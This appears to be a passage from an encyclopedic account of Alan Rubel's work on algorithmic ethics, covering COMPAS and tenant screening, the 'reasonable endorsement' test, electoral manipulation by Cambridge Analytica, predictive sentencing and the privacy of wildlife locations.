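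A later chapter adds the case of Carmen Arroyo. In July 2015 an accident left her son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself. She wanted him to move in with her, and the manager of her apartment complex had him screened with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product. CrimSAFE reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record, although he had never been convicted of a crime. It did not give the date, nature or outcome of any charge, even to the manager, who turned him down anyway.

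### What people could reasonably endorse

The book proposes a test to explain what is wrong in such cases. An action is permissible only if it fits principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. A person can endorse a principle because it agrees with her own values, or because it is a fair term of cooperation with people whose values differ. A bad teacher might hate to lose her job, but she could reasonably endorse a rule that schools may dismiss bad teachers.

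Rubel, Castro and Pham draw the test mainly from the moral philosophers Immanuel Kant, John Rawls, T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit, who each connect respect for persons with principles that people could accept or could not reasonably reject. Rubel and his colleagues think the differences between these views matter little for the cases in the book.

Whether people could reasonably endorse an automated decision system depends on four factors. The first is reliability, meaning consistent accuracy. The second is responsibility, or whether the system judges people on matters for which they can and should answer. A teacher cannot help it if her classroom has no air conditioning, and although she could perhaps raise test scores by bringing snacks to every class, nobody could reasonably demand it. The third is the stakes. Teachers might welcome an unreliable score that only they could see, but not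 one that could end their careers. The fourth is relative burden, or whether the system burdens some people more than others for arbitrary or unjustifiable reasons, or in a way that adds to their existing disadvantages.

On these criteria, COMPAS does badly when courts use it for sentencing. Researchers associated with Northpointe found it accurate in about 68 percent of cases, which Rubel, Castro and Pham call moderately reliable. Its questionnaire asks how old the defendant was when his parents separated and whether a parent was ever arrested, and no defendant is responsible for either. The stakes are also high, since prison is the harshest punishment Wisconsin law allows. The same scores would be easier to accept if officials used them, as Northpointe intended, to decide who needs drug treatment or help with housing.

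The relative burden is harder to assess. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe answered that defendants with the same risk level reoffended at the same rate, whatever their race. Both can be right, as the book shows with simplified numbers for an imaginary program, where 80 percent of the people labeled high risk reoffend and 20 percent of those labeled low risk do.

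| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 300 | 150 |
| Labeled high risk | 200 | 50 |
| Labeled high risk, and reoffend | 160 | 40 |
| Labeled high risk, but do not reoffend | 40 | 10 |
| Share of the group wrongly labeled high risk | 13% | 7% |

A high-risk label means the same for both groups, but a Black defendant is twice as likely to receive one wrongly. The authors add that, in this imaginary world, both groups use illegal drugs at similar rates, but the police stop and search Black people more often, and the program is trained on the resulting arrests.

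They then imagine a second program that wrongly labels people of both races at the higher rate. It treats white defendants worse than the first program does and Black defendants no better, yet they find it less objectionable and conclude that an uneven burden matters in its own right. But the two examples differ in another way, because in the second the police have also stopped discriminating. The comparison therefore gives good support to the objection that a system should not add to an existing injustice, but weaker support to an objection to unequal error rates as such.

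The test sets a minimum, so a system that passes it may still be wrong for other reasons. The book also gives no formula for combining the factors, so it does not establish how accurate a program would have to be before a court could use it to send someone to prison.

### Why harm and bias are not enough

Much criticism of algorithms concerns the harm they do and their bias against particular groups. Rubel, Castro and Pham agree with much of it but think it misses part of the problem, and they use Loomis's case to show why. Given his record and the facts of the crime, he might have received the same sentence without COMPAS, in which case it did not harm him. He is white, so he did not suffer from the program's apparent bias against Black defendants. They still think the court wronged him, because it subjected him to a system that people in his position could not reasonably endorse.

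A person can also be harmed without being wronged, as when a school dismisses a teacher for good reason. The complaint in Houston is that the district had no adequate reason to think its scores identified bad teachers.

The dispute over COMPAS shows that a system can satisfy one measure of fairness and violate another. When groups are arrested at different rates, it may be impossible for any program to satisfy both. Someone has to decide which measure matters in a given setting, because the measures don't determine that. The authors therefore treat "this system is unfair" as a conclusion that needs an argument, and they offer the four factors as considerations to use in making that argument.

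### Information owed, and information withheld

The Arroyos could complain that the system was unreliable and the stakes were high. Rubel, Castro and Pham think the family could also complain about what they did not know. They compare Carmen Arroyo with Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who lost a job at the Red Cross after a background check attributed to her a drug charge against an Illinois woman with the same name. Taylor knew what she had to disprove, but Arroyo could not contest the charge against her son because nobody told her what it was.

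*What We Informationally Owe Each Other* (2021), the chapter on these cases, bases a claim to information on two aspects of agency. Practical agency is the ability to act effectively on one's values. A person can correct her file before she loses a home or a job only if she learns what is in it early enough. Cognitive agency is the ability to understand one's situation and decide what to think about it. A person whom a landlord has already rejected may be unable to reverse the decision, but she still has a claim to know why it happened.

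The second claim extends Rubel's argument about the PATRIOT Act, that a library patron who is secretly monitored has a complaint even if she would have borrowed the same books anyway. It is also why Rubel, Castro and Pham find American law on background checks inadequate. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires screening companies either to notify the people they screen or to keep strict procedures for accuracy. A company can therefore comply without notifying anyone, and the law sets no deadline for a notice to arrive.

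The claim is not absolute, and other considerations can outweigh it. Rubel, Castro and Pham do not think people have a right to every fact that bears on their lives, or that a single kind of disclosure is enough. In discussing European data protection law, they distinguish explanations of how a whole system works from explanations of a specific decision. The latter include "counterfactual" explanations, which tell a person what would have led to a different result. CrimSAFE reported only its verdict, so Carmen Arroyo received none of these explanations.

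Social media pose the opposite problem, because users have more information than they can sort. "Epistemic Paternalism Online" describes people who unintentionally enclose themselves in feeds that leave out relevant sources. Epistemic paternalism means interfering with what people see or read, without asking them, in order to improve what they believe or know. The authors defend it on grounds of autonomy, though their book acknowledges that paternalism can insult people by distrusting their judgment. They hold that autonomy requires a certain competence in forming beliefs, and that some online environments damage it. They conclude that platforms may, and sometimes should, go beyond removing appalling material and change what users see in order to protect that competence. The book discusses demoting false news and breaking up echo chambers, and its examples include vaccine hesitancy and "incel"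 communities on Reddit.

This justification does not extend to promoting whatever keeps people scrolling, or to steering them toward opinions the platform's owners like. By the book's own standard for background checks, users also seem to have a claim to know that a platform is demoting certain sources, and roughly why.

### Reception

Sanfilippo (2022) reviewed the book for the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology*, and Rubel discussed it on the podcast New Books Network. Scott Hill offered a detailed philosophical criticism in *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, published in *AI and Ethics*. Hill thinks Rubel, Castro and Pham are largely right about what is wrong with the algorithms but do not need their theory to show it.

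He begins with a counterexample in which a few survivors of a nuclear war live under an AI that treats them well but will torture and kill them all if they ever agree on a moral principle. It would still be permissible for one survivor to hug another. But they could not all reasonably endorse a principle permitting hugs, because agreeing on one would get them all tortured and killed. The reasonable endorsement test therefore gives the wrong answer.

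A defender of the test could reply that it concerns whether a principle is acceptable because of what it permits. The survivors have a strong reason to avoid agreeing but no objection to hugging. The authors would then have to say which reasons for withholding endorsement count, which they don't do when they state the test.

Hill puts more weight on the point that the four factors are enough to explain why using an algorithm is wrong. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, will also object to unreliable scores in high-stakes decisions. So will a virtue ethicist, who looks at the character that an action expresses or encourages. Hill therefore suggests a "Convergence Test", on which using an algorithm is wrong if every plausible moral theory and common sense agree that it is.

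Rubel and colleagues partly anticipate this. They expect other principles of social agreement to support the same verdicts in their cases, but warn that readers who do not value autonomy will probably remain unpersuaded. Hill shows that this warning is too pessimistic about sentencing and teacher evaluation. But his test cannot settle cases where theories disagree, and they may disagree about some of the book's most distinctive claims. If COMPAS made no difference to Loomis's sentence, a consequentialist can condemn the general practice but will find it hard to say that the court wronged Loomis. A consequentialist will have similar difficulty defending a rejected tenant's claim to an explanation that comes too late to help her, so the appeal to autonomy matters more in these two cases than in the ones Hill examines.

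Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) took up the idea of agency laundering in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, applying it to software that explains its own decisions after making them. They worry that developers could use these explanations to launder their agency, although many people hope the explanations will make it easier to hold developers responsible. A program that appears to give reasons may seem like something people can blame, and a person who has received an explanation may seem to have had more control over the outcome than she did.

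The evidence for the first worry is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed algorithms for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, but those findings do not show that adding an explanation increases the blame. Their argument still exposes a risk in the book's demand for information. A landlord could tell a rejected applicant exactly which record produced her result without answering for his own decision to let a program choose his tenants.

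## Directing the Information School and later writing, 2021–2026

Rubel succeeded Kyung-Sun Kim as director of the Information School in spring 2021, shortly before *Algorithms and Autonomy* came out. The University of Wisconsin–Madison announced a three-year term, but he stayed until 2025. His successor is Greg Downey, who studies the history and geography of information work, according to the UW–Madison School of Journalism and Mass Communication's page *Greg Downey*.

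In fall 2022 the school launched an undergraduate major in information science and welcomed the second class of a master's program in information, Rubel wrote in *From the Director's Chair*. The major had about 500 students by fall 2025, according to The Daily Cardinal's *CDIS Director to be inaugural dean of College of Computing* (2026). Looking back on Rubel's term, the UW–Madison Information School (2025) mentions new faculty in cybersecurity and information ethics. Castro, who was in Florida when the book appeared, had joined the school by early 2024. He teaches a course on the ethics of data and algorithms and works with addiction researchers on bias in algorithms for treating opioid use disorder, according to the UW–Madison Department of Philosophy's page *Clinton Castro*. In July 2026 the school joined the university's new College of Computing and Artificial Intelligence.

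### Manipulating an electorate

In the book's chapter on democracy, *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) discuss when a government's use of power is legitimate, meaning justified. They adapt an answer from the political philosopher Fabienne Peter. A policy can be legitimate because citizens have agreed to it, for instance by voting, or because it is good and people have sound reasons to believe that it is. The better the evidence for a policy, the less its legitimacy depends on popular support. Either way, citizens have to judge for themselves, so technology that interferes with their judgment makes it harder for them to confer legitimacy on their government's actions.

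Software can do this without deceiving anyone. PredPol marks boxes on a city map where it predicts crime. When Santa Cruz, California, tried it in July 2011, burglaries were 27 percent lower than in the previous July. The authors point out that one month in one city proves little, and police elsewhere later used such forecasts for other purposes. Los Angeles police sent helicopters over the marked areas, and in some cities officers stayed inside the boxes questioning people. Evidence about burglary does not show that these other uses work, but it makes the whole practice look tested, so citizens have trouble judging what the police are doing.

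The chapter's other cases are about elections. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in London, obtained data from a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, but it also collected data about their friends, perhaps 87 million people in all. The company used such data to aim advertising at voters according to their psychological profiles, first for Ted Cruz's 2016 presidential campaign and then for Donald Trump's. Meanwhile the Internet Research Agency, an influence operation backed by the Russian state, tried to enrage people on every side by running fake American groups on social media, with names such as "Blacktivist" and "Stop All Immigrants".

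A woman who joined Blacktivist because she cared about police shootings would probably disown her support for the group if she learned that Russian agents had built it to exploit her anger. Rubel and his co-authors therefore conclude that her support was not autonomous, using John Christman's theory of autonomy, which Rubel had earlier applied to library readers. They add that the Russian campaigns spread falsehoods, played on strong emotions and drew people out of real communities into fake ones.

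That argument applies to individuals one at a time, and it is hard to show that many people were affected so deeply. About 126 million people saw the agency's material on Facebook, most of them without much effect on their autonomy. It is also unclear how well Cambridge Analytica's methods worked. Aleksandr Kogan, the psychologist who supplied the quiz data, said that the company had tried to sell "magic". Cruz's campaign credited psychological profiling with its victory in Iowa, but stopped using it after losing South Carolina.

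In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy* (2022), Pham, Rubel and Castro look at the electorate as a whole. Their main example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, where one major party drew mainly on Indo-Caribbean voters and the other on Afro-Caribbean voters. A pensioner named Percy Villafana had stood with his arms folded and refused to let the prime minister cross his property on a campaign walk. His gesture became the symbol of a protest movement called "Do So". Cambridge Analytica, working for the mainly Indo-Caribbean party, secretly amplified the movement with graffiti that seemed to come from young people, and turned it into a call not to vote.

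Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive, explained the plan in a sales presentation. The company expected young people of both groups to enjoy the campaign, but Indo-Caribbean parents to make their children vote anyway. Nix said that turnout among people aged 18 to 35 differed by about 40 percent as a result and that this swung the election by about 6 percent. He later denied that the company ever suppressed votes.

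Pham and his co-authors call this "emergent manipulation". Adapting an idea from the philosopher Michael Klenk, they say that someone manipulates a group by trying to get it to do something without caring whether the method reveals any reason to do it. The manipulation is emergent when it exists at the level of the group and does not depend on which members respond. Do So combined two forms of it. "Stochastic" manipulation reaches a great many people in order to influence a few, and "fragmented" manipulation reaches people through local sources they trust while the real sponsor stays hidden.

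To explain why this threatens legitimacy, they imagine an assembly whose members all want to build a public clinic. Rumors spread that some of them will not pay their share, which gives each member reason to vote against the clinic, even though everyone would have paid. No member is irrational or badly informed about clinics, but the assembly cannot act on its own will because its members have lost trust in one another. In Trinidad and Tobago, a young man might stand by his decision to stay home, but according to Pham and colleagues, young voters *as a group* could not stand by theirs, because the campaign suppressed their vote and ignored their interest in voting. The Russian operation did further damage by undermining trust in institutions such as the news media, which citizens need to judge policies.

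Ordinary campaigns also contact millions of people in the hope of moving a few, so the stochastic element cannot be what is wrong with Do So. Its hidden sponsor and its indifference to young people's reasons are more plausible objections. The evidence that the campaign changed the result comes largely from Nix, whom the paper describes as prone to exaggeration. The paper defines manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do, so even a failed campaign would count, though it would not have distorted the election. A critic who accepts the paper's argument no longer has to find a voter who lost her autonomy, but still has to show that the campaign reduced turnout or trust.

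### A column on disinformation

Rubel returned to the subject of online influence in *The Human Side of Technology*, a Fall 2024 column for a university magazine. The column discusses *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and several individuals sued the Biden administration, arguing that federal agencies had violated the First Amendment by urging social media companies to remove or demote certain posts. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether they were right.

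Rubel writes that understanding such a case requires some technical knowledge, including how malicious actors use AI-controlled bots to spread misinformation and exploit the algorithms that choose what people see. He then lists the remaining questions: how to recognize disinformation, whether companies are responsible for stopping it, and how far the government may go. He expects similar cases to return but does not say how courts should decide them. In "Epistemic Paternalism Online" he and his co-authors had defended platforms that demote misleading material. That defense does not settle what officials may ask platforms to do, since a government can use such requests to silence its critics.

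The remark about bots does not express a position on AI policy, and PhilPeople lists no publications by Rubel on generative AI, the risks of advanced AI or AI regulation.

### Longer sentences for likely reoffenders

In 2013 a Wisconsin court convicted Paul Zilly of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. His lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in county jail, but then the judge saw Zilly's score from COMPAS, the program that also scored Eric Loomis, and thought it was about as bad as it could be. He rejected the agreement and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison, followed by three years of supervision.

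In *Does predictive sentencing make sense?* (2024), Castro, Rubel and Lindsey Schwartz, a philosopher at Denison University, argue that no plausible theory of punishment supports predictive sentencing. They use the term for giving convicted people longer sentences just because a forecast rates them likely to reoffend or be arrested again. They don't object to using forecasts to decide who gets supervision or therapy. In their book, Rubel, Castro and Pham had criticized COMPAS for its limited reliability and its questions about childhood. The new objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate program, and to a judge who made the forecast without a computer.

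Consequentialists justify punishment by its good results, so they would need evidence that the extra time reduces crime. One study of California's three-strikes law found that it deterred about 31,000 crimes a year at a cost of about $4.6 billion, or nearly $150,000 per crime. Another estimated that spending roughly the same sum on police would prevent about a million crimes. Longer sentences also prevent crime by keeping offenders in prison, but prison can make people more likely to offend after release. The authors cite a 2017 review by David Roodman, who concluded that these effects cancel out and that the best estimate of the effect of additional imprisonment on crime in the United States is zero.

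Retributivists justify punishment by what the offender has already done, and most of them think it should be proportionate to the offense. The authors imagine a driver, Hanlon, who is caught speeding and is likely to speed again. That likelihood does not make his past driving more dangerous. It does not make him more blameworthy either, because it might come from a brain lesion he knows nothing about, in which case he would deserve less punishment. Other retributivists say that offenders forfeit some of their rights, or that punishment takes back an unfair advantage. But the chance that Hanlon will speed again does not mean he violated more rights or gained a greater advantage on that drive.

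Castro and colleagues argue that the remaining theories of punishment do not justify predictive sentencing either. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart combined the two approaches, holding that punishment should aim to reduce crime but that retributive principles should decide who receives it. Predictive sentencing meets neither requirement. Some philosophers think punishment expresses society's condemnation of a crime, but a forecast identifies only a tendency, and the state should not condemn people for tendencies they may never act on. Others think punishment educates offenders morally, but longer sentences seem to teach them little of value. Still others think offenders tacitly consent to punishment by breaking the law, but few offenders know about these forecasts, and it is hard to see why they would reasonably consent to a practice with no other justification.

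The authors also argue that the extra time is not legal punishment, because it responds to a crime the person might commit rather than one he has committed.

A defender of forecasts can reply that what an offender deserves sets only a range of sentences, a view associated with the legal scholar Norval Morris. If a burglar deserves between two and four years, any sentence in that range is proportionate, and the court may use his risk of reoffending to choose one. This also answers much of the objection about legal punishment, since the burglar never serves more than his crime warrants. *Assessing Risk* (2019) reports that the 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, endorsed considering risk at sentencing, especially to spare lower-risk defendants from prison.

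Castro, Rubel and Schwartz reply that even on mixed theories of this kind, the extra time must do some good, and that the evidence suggests it does not. But Roodman's estimate is about additional imprisonment in general. Forecasts are supposed to identify the people whose confinement would prevent the most crime, and holding them longer could do good even if the average effect is zero, because holding others longer could do harm. They point out that COMPAS would probably rate most three-strikes defendants as high risk. This supports their argument about deterrence but is little evidence about the effects of confining such people. Their case is therefore stronger against adding time beyond what an offender deserves than against choosing a sentence within a deserved range.

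### Snowy Owls and animal privacy

*Digital Platforms, Privacy, and the Ethics of Wildlife Information Sharing* (2025), which Rubel wrote with Martin Kaehrle and Robert Streiffer, treats sharing an owl's location online as a question of privacy. Sharing a location can draw crowds like those that disrupted traffic in New Glarus, Wisconsin, after a Snowy Owl appeared there in December 2024. The owl died less than two months after it appeared. Kaehrle, a birder and Rubel's doctoral student, had the idea for the paper. Streiffer had previously worked with Rubel on food labels and presidential candidates.

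They want social media groups to ban posts that give the precise locations of rare birds, Yanny (2025) reported in *Sharing Rare Bird Locations Can Cause Unnecessary Stress on the Animals*. Kaehrle told her that platforms could also delay the information until migration is over, or name only the state. The birding platform eBird already hides the locations of some "sensitive species", but not those of Wisconsin's visiting Snowy Owls. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Support Snowy Owls by Respecting their Space* (2024) also advises against sharing wildlife locations in real time, because crowds stress the animals.

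*How to Observe and Report Owls*, an article in the journal of the Wisconsin Society for Ornithology, counts the New Glarus owl among the birds that well-meaning observers have harmed. But it also reports that the owl was emaciated and had parasites, so hunger and disease could have killed it without the observers. The harm done by people is clearer in other cases. In *An expanded role for animal privacy and relational ethics*, Kaehrle, Rubel and Streiffer (2025) cite reports of photographers who shook trees to make roosting owls open their eyes. In Alberta, a pair of Barred Owls abandoned their nest after people repeatedly played recorded calls.

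One objection is that people can call this cruel without calling it a violation of privacy. Kaehrle and colleagues reply that a general duty to respect privacy can rest on more basic interests, such as avoiding stress, even if a particular disclosure does no harm. They define privacy as limits on another party's access to information about an individual, so an owl can have privacy without understanding the concept. The definition keeps the three-part structure of Rubel's 2011 definition, which referred instead to the judgments others could make.

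Simon Coghlan and Adam Cardilini object that an animal has an interest in privacy only if it avoids observation for its own sake, not just to escape pain or injury. That seems too strict, because a woman who hides her address from a violent former husband may care only about her safety and still have an interest in privacy. But the case for animal privacy cannot draw on much of Rubel's earlier work, such as the library patron's complaint that secret monitoring gives her a false picture of her situation. It is hard to see how an owl could have that complaint about a hidden camera that never disturbs it.

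Kaehrle and his co-authors add that some people owe wild animals more than others do. A platform that spreads sightings helps cause the crowds, and one that presents itself as supporting conservation has taken on a duty to do so. HerpMapper, a site for recording reptiles and amphibians, shows the public only the county where someone saw an animal. The authors also imagine an agency that puts GPS collars on elephants to protect them from poachers. The agency has reason to collect the elephants' locations and to keep them from the public, even if tourists would pay for the information.
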